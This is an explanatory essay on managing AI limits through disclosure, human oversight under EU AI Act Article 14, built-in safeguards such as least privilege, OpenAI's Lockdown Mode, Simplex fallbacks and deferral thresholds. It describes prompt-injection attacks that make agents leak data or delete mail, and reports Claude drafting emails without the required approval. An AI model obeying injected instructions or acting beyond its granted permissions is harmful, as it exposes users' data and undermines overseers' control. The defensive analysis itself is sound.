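In November, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement. The bank cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own action, even if the agent misreads its instructions or the customer's password leaks from the agent to someone else. Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had permission and makes the customer responsible for monitoring it. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

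Other banks have taken similar steps:

- Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.
- Ally Bank emailed customers that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).
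- Citizens and PNC have made changes like Citi's, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said of customers who use outside agents, "There's a liability transfer" (quoted in More, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*).

The banks have real security concerns. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that when an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer. But the banks also have money at stake. Agents could move customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest, which would cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate cited there. Several banks are also building their own AI assistants, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*.

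Citi's section does a poor job of disclosing the agents' limits. It contains no failure rate and names no task that agents handle badly. Citi is poorly placed to supply either, because other companies build the agents and hold the test results. Customers learn who will pay for a mistake but not how likely one is. Citi also expects them to check that an agent's actions are accurate and complete, though an agent could empty an account before its owner next looks at it.

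The warnings may not settle who pays. The federal Regulation E limits customers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers and requires banks to investigate reported errors, according to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming*. In *New Reg E Liability*, the lawyer Lande (2026) argues that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under this regulation.

It is hard to decide which transfers count as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is generally not unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The rule was written with people in mind, and regulators have indicated that the law on AI agents may need clarifying. Citi's terms make an exception for what applicable law provides.

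Supporters of disclosure can accept most of this criticism, because telling people about a risk and making them pay for it are separate decisions. A provider can publish a system's failure rate and still compensate people when it fails. The AI Act partly separates the two. Article 9 requires providers to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to control those that remain. Providers still have these duties after they give deployers the information in Article 13. Saying nothing would not protect customers either, since a bank could still refuse to refund them and they would have had no warning.

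A fair notice also gives people a choice they can act on. National Law Review advises banks to use plain language and to show the warning when a customer is most likely to be connecting an agent. It also says a bank must be able to act when a customer withdraws an agent's access. First Internet Bank's *How AI Can Help You Understand Your Finances* describes a more limited choice. Customers can let an AI assistant read their account data without giving it their password, and can end the connection at any time, but the assistant cannot move money.

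Better wording does not fully answer the objection, because a precise warning can shift blame more effectively than a vague one. If the junior doctor misses a collapsed lung after reading "misses about 4 in 10", the X-ray company has a stronger defence than if she had read "performance may vary". That defence is fair only if she had the time and training to read the image herself, or a radiologist to call. The company cannot give her those by rewriting the notice, so the hospital has to provide them before it relies on a warning.

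## The case for a human overseer who can step in

A notice can only describe known failures, and tests never cover every situation. Supporters of human oversight worry more about the failures nobody has found yet, so they want a person to watch the system in use, spot problems and have the power to act.

### What a person can add

A person often has information that the system does not receive. For example, some people with type 1 diabetes use a pump that sets their insulin dose from a glucose sensor, and the sensor can be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes how users compare the pump's advice with how they feel, which the software cannot do. A user who is shaky and sweating while the screen shows a normal level can prick her finger to test her blood, then switch to manual dosing.

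Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a similar pump in its non-binding guide to the EU's oversight rules. A faulty device misreads the patient's blood and the system proposes a wrong dose. No doctor reviews the dose, so the patient injects it.

People can also notice problems that the designers never considered. Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool buys new beds, and a metal rail now crosses every image from one ward. The company never tested for this. A radiologist who sees that the ward has had no alarms for a week can look at the images, find the rail and switch the tool off for that ward the same afternoon.

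The other part of the argument is that someone should answer for the decision. A radiologist can explain to a patient's family why she relied on the tool, and her employer or a court can judge whether she acted reasonably.

Human overseers can be useful without being more accurate than the system. They only need to catch some failures that the system and its designers miss, and to prevent more harm than they cause when they step in wrongly.

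### Article 14, point by point

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify what test evidence they need, but for the radiologist who oversees the X-ray tool, that evidence would include the following.

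- **(a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation.** She needs the sensitivity for each type of machine, the number of images behind each figure and a list of conditions nobody tested. She also needs the normal range of each monitoring signal. "12 alarms today" tells her little unless she knows that the tool usually raises 20 to 35.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reminder on the screen gives her no idea how strong the effect is. A user test might show that doctors found 15 of 20 collapsed lungs when reading alone, but only 11 after the tool had wrongly shown "not flagged".
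- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** She needs to know how well the confidence figures match results on each type of machine, and what share of alarms are real in her hospital. If that share is 15%, an alarm is a reason to look again but not to start treatment.
- **(d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** She needs a comparison of people and the tool on the same kinds of image. If doctors find 75% of collapsed lungs on portable images and the tool finds 60%, she has good reason to keep the tool's "not flagged" results off those wards.
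- **(e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** She needs the results of a stop test, including what happened to images already waiting. If stopping the tool leaves 40 images with no result and no reader, the hospital has not reached a safe state.

Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

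*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the five points a loose collection. Point (e) names a stop button, but point (a) does not define understanding. Automation bias is only one of several biases that affect oversight. The list also leaves out the system's input, a serious gap for the X-ray tool because the tool's known weakness depends on which machine took the image. A European standard on logging, transparency and oversight may settle some of this, but it was still in development when AESIA published its guide in December 2025.

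Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, so having someone present is not enough. He points out that outsiders can see whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence of whether that person could overturn a wrong result.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a more direct way to judge an operator's position. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an operator is effective only if she meets four conditions:

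- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an override that colleagues routinely ignore. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the problem.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. She does not need perfect knowledge.
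- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do and carry it out. Someone short of sleep may be unable to, and so may someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while almost nothing happens.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A hiring manager may struggle with this if she has to prevent unfair rejections and also deliver the strongest shortlist.

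Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well and self-control in part, but contains little about intentions. A hospital could therefore give the radiologist good figures and a working stop button, then undermine both by judging her on how many images she clears per hour.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that feeling accountable may make operators more attentive, but accountability can also work against the hospital's aims. An operator who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may accept results she doubts, especially if accepting them takes no paperwork.

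Sterz and colleagues draw the four conditions from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and do not test them in an experiment. They also leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting.

### Oversight at three levels

One operator can rarely meet all four conditions for every kind of failure. A radiologist can correct a single result, but she cannot retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers:

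- in real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual results before they cause harm;
- in systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way others use it;
- in compliance oversight, people check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties, and can require changes.

People in every layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They pass problems they cannot solve to another layer. One person can work in several layers.

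Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing all this down and apply it to a hypothetical system that scores recorded job interviews. The system's known limitation is that its transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor. The effect is worse for applicants whose first language is not English, so they may receive unfairly low scores.

| Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
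| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Technician | Changes in scores across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Reports from the other two | Decide whether the problem is one of fairness, stop the scoring and suggest solutions |

Each person reports problems to the other two. Completing the template also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. But Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

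### What overseers say they need

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked students' answers. The participants worked in four groups and had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them started re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, but found this slow and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on answers where the AI was more likely to be wrong or an error would matter most. These included unusual answers, those with full or zero marks, and those of students just below the pass mark.

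The participants wanted four things:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities;
- information about what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions;
- a way to make a meaningful contribution;
- contact with other overseers, and in some groups with the AI as a kind of colleague.

The first two needs are connected. One participant said it was hard to focus on overseeing the system because they had so little information about it. If the participants had known which kinds of answer the AI marked badly, they could have started by checking those.

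They then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting individual answers, because approving each answer drew them back into marking. Some groups gave the AI a human or animal character, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias.

These ideas are useful, but they come from a small group doing a task with no emergencies, and nobody tested whether the new designs helped people catch more errors. Some will not transfer to other settings. For example, a hospital cannot remove the sign-off for each X-ray if a doctor has to take responsibility for each patient.

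### The operator's workplace

The hospital can use these findings to design the radiologist's job. Her screen should show the known limitations that apply to the images in front of her. Beside them, she needs a few signals with their normal ranges:

- alarms on each ward;
- the share of alarms that doctors dismiss;
- images the tool could not process.

When a signal leaves its range, she should be able to open the images behind it, because she could not have seen the metal rail from the number alone.

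She also needs enough time. Suppose the tool leaves 60 portable images unflagged each day and she needs two minutes to read each one. If the hospital gives her one hour, she can read only half of them. The hospital can give her a second hour or stop using the tool on some wards, but telling her to read faster would only hide the shortage of time.

Even two hours would cover only the weakness the company already knows about. With another ten minutes a day, she could read five images picked at random from the rest, or 150 in a 30-day month. If a visible fault affected 1 in 50 of those images, her sample would include at least one example in about 95% of months. For a fault that affected 1 in 1,000, that would drop to 14%, so she would also depend on reports from the wards.

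It also matters when she sees the tool's result. Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing a system's result first can sway a person's judgement. The hospital could mix some flagged images into her queue and hide the tool's result until she has recorded her own. This adds reading time, and people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first.

Before she starts, she should practise on the tool's known failures. Sterz and colleagues say that training with a system's errors can help people recognise them later. She could read the 40 portable images on which the company's tool missed a collapsed lung, mixed with images of healthy lungs, and then check which ones she got wrong. She could repeat the exercise with new images every few months. She should also keep reading some images without the tool, because Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the skills that oversight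 requires.

The overseer should have written authority to switch the tool off for one ward or the whole hospital without asking a manager first. A fixed threshold for switching it off is useful, but she should also be free to act on a suspicion, since nobody can set a threshold for a failure they have not imagined. The hospital needs a plan for who will read the images once the tool is off.

Finally, users need a way to report problems to the developers. A doctor on the ward could press "Report a problem", which would send the image, the tool's result and the software version to the radiologist and the company. In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues assign engineers to find the causes of problems that controllers report and turn them into technical specifications. The X-ray company needs someone to do the same. It should also reply by an agreed date, even if it has not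 found the cause, so that the radiologist knows whether to keep the tool off.

### Can oversight make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green's article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of this approach. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies expect. He argued that such policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a person checks its decisions.

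The X-ray tool shows how this could happen. Of 100 patients with a collapsed lung on a portable image, the tool finds 60 and misses 40. Suppose the radiologist has time to read half of the unflagged images and finds 75% of the collapsed lungs on them. She would catch 15 more, for a total of 75. A doctor who read every portable image without the tool would also find 75. The hospital could truthfully say that a senior radiologist oversees the tool, yet these patients would be no safer than before the hospital bought it.

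Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that in some studies people did catch a system's errors. They warn against either dismissing oversight or writing it into law before anyone has defined what makes it effective. Article 14 also provides a partial reply, because it treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that may remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including the one on accuracy. A provider therefore cannot use a human reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system.

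Green's remedy is compatible with both replies. He wants institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them as a safeguard. For the hospital, this means measuring how many missed cases the radiologist catches in the time she has. If the hospital cannot show a benefit, it should change the job or stop counting her as a safeguard.

### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame in a similar way, protecting the system and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. This is a serious objection to the argument that oversight makes someone answerable.

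People may also accept this role too readily. Some participants in the marking exercise felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish the work in their free time.

One reply follows from the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the hospital gave the radiologist 15 seconds per image, or the company never told her about portable machines, she lacked the knowledge she needed, and blaming her would be unfair. Several people can also be responsible for the same failure. A manager who knew that half the images would go unread, and could have paid for more time, shares the responsibility.

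However, this is a moral test, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating it as a legal one. An employer or court may still focus on the last person who could have stepped in. The hospital should therefore name in advance who is responsible for staffing, for deciding to use the tool on each ward and for acting on reports. A log of only the radiologist's clicks would mostly help people who want to blame her, so the hospital's records should also show how many images she had to read, how long she had, what the screen showed her and which of her reports nobody answered.

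## The case for building limits and fallbacks into the system

A warning helps only if someone reads it, and an overseer helps only while she is alert and has time. Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design, because a design change protects people without depending on anyone's attention.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a near-accident in May 2016 in which a built-in safeguard prevented a crash after a warning and a human overseer could not. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", but the pilot could not hear it. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times but had no control over the student's jet. Then the Automatic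 Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Auto GCAS protects against a human pilot's failure, but engineers can put the same kind of protection around an AI system.

### Design first, then protect, then inform

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* sets out its three options, in order of preference:

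1. make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur (for example, a single-use device that nobody can reuse);
2. add protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms;
3. give users safety information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

The manufacturer moves down the list only when the earlier options are impossible or do not reduce the risk enough. It must also check that each measure works and adds no new risk. If the remaining risk is too high and the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the device.

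On-screen warnings are hard to place in this order. BSI counts an alarm about an immediate hazard as a protective measure, while the Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, lists a pop-up about two interacting drugs as information. A useful test is whether the harm still happens if the user ignores the message. If the doctor ignores "Read the image yourself", the X-ray tool's miss goes uncorrected, so the company should count that message only as information.

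The AI Act uses a similar order for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(5), providers must remove or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and control the rest where appropriate. They must also provide the information in Article 13 and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit. The X-ray company can easily stop its tool from showing "not flagged" on portable images, so it would probably struggle to show that it had followed Article 9(5) if it only printed a warning.

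According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the Act also requires providers to test a system to identify the most suitable measures, and to set the metrics and thresholds beforehand. For example, the company could decide before testing that the tool will never show "not flagged" for a type of image on which its sensitivity is below 85%. A result of 60% would then lead to a restriction without any argument about whether 60% is good enough.

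Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page says that technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act therefore permits a fallback but does not specifically require one. The choice of backup also matters, because a second copy of the X-ray model would help if a server crashed but would miss the same collapsed lungs as the first.

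Engineers can build in limits before the model runs, on the actions it can take, while it controls something, or after it produces an answer.

### Refusing to run outside the operating conditions

The simplest limit is a check before the model runs. For the X-ray tool, it could work like this:

1. The company writes the operating conditions as facts that software can check, such as "patient aged 18 or over" and "machine on the tested list".
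2. The software reads those facts from the image file.
3. If a fact is missing or outside the conditions, the model does not run.
4. The image goes to the radiologist's queue, and the ward sees "Not analysed: patient under 18".
5. The software logs the refusal, so that the radiologist can see how often this happens.

Engineers can test such a check thoroughly because it contains only a few rules. But it cannot catch anything the file does not record, such as a new metal rail on a bed. Other software can estimate whether an image looks unlike the training images, but it will sometimes be wrong.

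### Removing permissions

An AI agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. The provider can list the actions a task needs and withhold the rest, which security engineers call least privilege. Software outside the model has to enforce the limit. For example, an email assistant that is only instructed never to delete messages may still delete them after reading an attacker's hidden text, which can't happen if the assistant has no delete function.

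OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies this idea to ChatGPT. OpenAI designed it for people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it. The company launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

The mode addresses prompt injections that make ChatGPT send private data to an attacker. Data can leave through any function that contacts the outside world. Even loading an image can leak data, if hidden instructions make ChatGPT put that data in the image's web address. The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these restrictions:

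| Function | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only saved copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users cannot let it access the network |
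| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can use files that people upload |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | OpenAI blocks live access and changes to outside services where they conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

OpenAI could instead have left these functions on and relied on a detector to spot attacks. But a detector has to recognise harmful instructions however the attacker words them, and an attacker who fails can try again.

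A fixed restriction does not depend on detecting an attack. In Lockdown Mode, no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, whether it is harmless or malicious. OpenAI calls such limits "deterministic", and turns some functions off entirely where it cannot give strong guarantees of this kind. It also keeps its other protections, including monitoring.

The mode blocks only the last step of the theft. Hidden instructions in a saved page or an uploaded file can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every leak, because data may still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of functions or new techniques. The mode also does not restrict Codex's network access. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an attack success rate with the mode on, so outsiders cannot tell how much it reduces the risk.

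Lockdown Mode still relies on people for some decisions. Personal users have to turn it on and can turn it off for a single chat, which a distorted answer could encourage them to do. In managed workspaces, administrators have to judge each app. OpenAI advises them not to allow an action that changes something if an attacker could see the result.

### Permissions in research and in products

Lockdown Mode is a blunt tool because it restricts trusted and untrusted websites alike. Researchers have proposed permission systems that users can adapt to their own needs. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 of these proposals with five commercial agents. They found three common aims:

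- little work for the user (12 proposals);
- rules with a precise formal basis (11);
- deterministic enforcement, either by fixed software or by the user's own decision (12).

No proposal fully achieved all three, though Michael and Roesner think it is technically possible. One difficulty is that users find it easiest to state rules in everyday language, which a language model may misread when turning it into exact rules. None of the proposals proved that its enforcement software was correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

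In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. These products tended to either prompt users for approval often or rely on AI checks that users could barely see or control. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to decide on approvals, also takes the second approach.

Some settings did not do what their names suggested. Claude sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when its permission to create them was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. Codex was clearer, with an AI reviewer that stayed off until the user turned it on, but users could not turn it on for only some tools.

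Michael and Roesner could not inspect how these products work internally, and the products may have changed since. But their results show why providers should test a permission setting as thoroughly as the model. A user who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably stop watching for unapproved actions.

### A simple controller that takes over

For machines that move, engineers can let a complex controller do the work while a simpler one stands by. They call this the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. It has three parts:

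- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which offers no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. For a vehicle heading towards a wall, the limit is:

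highest safe speed = √(2 × a × d)

Here a is how hard the robot can brake and d is its distance to the wall. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can safely travel at up to 4 metres per second when the wall is 4 metres away, but only 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. The monitor also needs a margin for delay, because if it checks every tenth of a second, a robot moving at 4 metres per second could travel another 40 centimetres before it brakes.

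In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built limits and a fallback into the control system of a small rover. A neural network steered the rover along a 20-metre corridor while a monitor used a laser sensor to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover got closer to one, a safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

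When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end without a collision.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller in Simplex need not do the same job as the complex one. The rover's safe controller could not navigate the corridor, but it could slow down and stop. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers also do not have to repeat the safety checks whenever the main controller changes. This is an advantage with AI models, which providers update often. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup.

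This approach is harder to apply to agents that use language models. Engineers can calculate a safe distance from a wall, but they have no comparable formula for deciding whether an email is safe to send. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that these agents fail through faulty reasoning and by not following procedures, and it describes how to adapt such methods as an open question. Vehicles raise further questions about what the fallback should do after it takes over.

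### Abstention and deferral

A system can also hold back an answer after the model has produced one. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. In abstention, the model is trained to choose "I don't know". In deferral, software outside the model compares the model's confidence with a threshold and hands off cases below it. The deployer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

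With a higher confidence threshold, the system answers fewer cases but usually gets a larger share of them right. In tests of AI models and agents, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that dropping the least confident 10% of attempts raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average. In one breakdown, the least confident fifth contained half of all the errors, so reviewers who checked only that fifth would miss the other half.

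A deployer can set the threshold by starting from the highest error rate it will accept. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that tries different thresholds on cases with known answers and allows for chance in the results. Suppose the limit is 5%. A threshold that gives 4 errors in 200 answers passes because the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 4.5%, but one that gives 6 errors fails because the true rate could be almost 6%. The result holds only if new cases resemble the test cases.

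This method ignores the cost of review and the reviewer's own mistakes. A better rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of review plus the expected cost of human error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) sets out a rule of this kind. If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, the system should refer a case when:

r × E > c + h × E

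Here r is the chance that the model is wrong, h is the chance that the reviewer is wrong, E is the cost of a mistake, and c is the cost of a review.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide claims. A wrong decision costs €400 on average, a caseworker's review costs €20, and caseworkers get 5% of these claims wrong. Referring a claim to a caseworker therefore costs €20 + 0.05 × €400 = €40 on average. If the model has a 15% chance of being wrong about a claim, leaving the decision to the model costs €60 on average, so the office should refer the claim. At 6%, the model's decision costs €24, so the office should accept it. The two options cost the same at 10%.

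If a mistake cost €4,000, the office should refer any claim with more than a 5.5% chance of error. The threshold never falls below 5%, however much a mistake costs, because caseworkers have a 5% error rate themselves and it makes no sense to refer a claim to someone more likely to get it wrong.

If caseworkers can review only 100 claims a day, the office should send them the 100 for which review is expected to save the most. Each further review would then save less than the one before.

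### What poor calibration does to the rule

The software has to use the model's confidence because the true chance of error is unknown. The table shows what happens to two groups of 1,000 claims when that confidence is wrong.

| | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error according to the model | 5% | 15% |
| True chance of error | 20% | 3% |
| What the rule does | Accepts the model's decisions | Refers every claim |
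| Resulting cost | €80,000 | €40,000 |
| Cost of the better choice | €40,000 | €12,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 200, instead of 50 | 50, instead of 30 |

Underconfidence wastes caseworkers' time and leads to more wrong decisions, because caseworkers make more mistakes than the model on these claims. Language models are more likely to be overconfident. The confidence they state is generally too high, according to *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), so a system that relies on it will refer too few cases.

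The office can correct this by checking past decisions for each type of claim. If the model reports 95% confidence on handwritten claims but is right on only 80% of them, the office should use 80% in the rule, which would then refer those claims.

### Lost usefulness and false blocks

Restrictions also take away useful functions. People who use Lockdown Mode lose deep research and up-to-date web pages. If a hospital bars the X-ray tool from portable images, it loses the 60 in 100 collapsed lungs that the tool would have found, which matters on a night when no radiologist is on duty. It is best to make the limit as narrow as the test finding allows. The tool's weakness is missed cases, so the company can remove the "not flagged" result on portable images and keep the alarms.

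Safeguards can also block harmless actions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and an automatic check blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would block about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Users who see 100 false blocks for each correct one will look for a way to turn the check off.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the Auto GCAS designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system first prompts the pilot, takes over only if the pilot does not respond, and then returns control. In tests on 103 flights, it pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

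Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to intervene because it calculates the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the ground. Software cannot tell a harmful payment from a legitimate one as reliably, so a payment agent's provider has to choose between a fixed limit that also blocks some legitimate payments and a check that will sometimes be wrong.

### When the safeguard fails

Monitors and backups can fail too. If a controller heads into danger once in 1,000 hours and its monitor fails to catch danger 1 time in 100, the system has an accident about once in 100,000 hours, provided the two failures are independent. If the controller and the monitor use the same camera, dirt on the lens could make both fail at once. Hobbs and colleagues add that safety guarantees do not hold if the real system behaves very differently from the engineers' model of it.

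Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the monitor its own laser sensor and running it in an isolated part of the computer with no internet access, though they acknowledge that this made the system considerably more complex. They also kept the rover's side safety zones small, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered the small zones sufficient at the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second. The simulated attack doubled that speed, so one test without a crash is weak evidence that the side zones would prevent a crash in a real attack.

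Medical models rarely abstain where it matters clinically, according to the research that *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. A hospital that uses the deferral rule should measure how often doctors are wrong on the cases the system refers to them, because their error rate on those cases may be higher than usual.

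A built-in limit also depends on someone's attention, but earlier, while the tool is being built. An engineer has to know about portable machines, write the rule and account for images with no machine label. She has more time than a doctor on a night shift, and colleagues can check her work. But any mistake she makes affects every hospital that uses the tool. The company could let each hospital's radiologist add a restriction immediately, such as "do not analyse images from Ward 6". It could also require its own engineers to review the test evidence before anyone removes an original limit.

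## Do people act on what they are told about a system's limits?

The argument for disclosure assumed that a doctor who learns about the portable-machine weakness will read those images herself and keep following the tool on the others. For that to happen, she must:

- read the notice;
- understand it;
- rely on the tool less on portable images, but not on images from fixed machines;
- make better decisions as a result.

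Researchers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. Each can fail even when the one before it succeeds.

### Reading and understanding

Researchers often ask people whether a notice influenced them, which is a poor way to find out whether they read it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about finance, health and AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.26 when it appeared in a banner at the top and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The survey was small and exploratory, but it shows how uninformative such ratings can be.

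Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, most participants found labels for an AI heart device easy to read and understand, but they may still have misunderstood them. The information that raised trust most was reassuring, such as regulatory approval, high performance and oversight by a health professional. A label that lists an approval beside a limitation could therefore make people more willing to use a device.

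People can also understand the risk and follow the system anyway. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to act as clinicians and sort invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on the 10 that had one particular mix of colours. In the third experiment, participants who noticed errors put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet people who had the AI's advice misclassified about a third of those 10 samples, compared with 4% for people working alone.

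### Why relying less may not help

Suppose a doctor reads 100 images and then sees that the tool disagrees with her on every one. The tool is right on 50 of them, and she is right on the other 50.

| | Right results she accepts (of 50) | Wrong results she accepts (of 50) | Her correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 | 30 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| "AI can make mistakes" | 35 | 25 | 35 + 25 = 60 |
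| A warning that helps her tell the cases apart | 39 | 20 | 39 + 30 = 69 |

The general warning stops her from accepting five wrong results, so a study that measured only over-reliance would call it a success. But it also makes her reject five right ones, and her accuracy stays the same. A warning improves accuracy only if:

w × (1 − q) > r × q

Here q is the share of disagreements in which the tool is right, and the warning lowers her rate of accepting wrong results by w and her rate of accepting right ones by r. If w and r are equal, the warning helps only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the disagreements.

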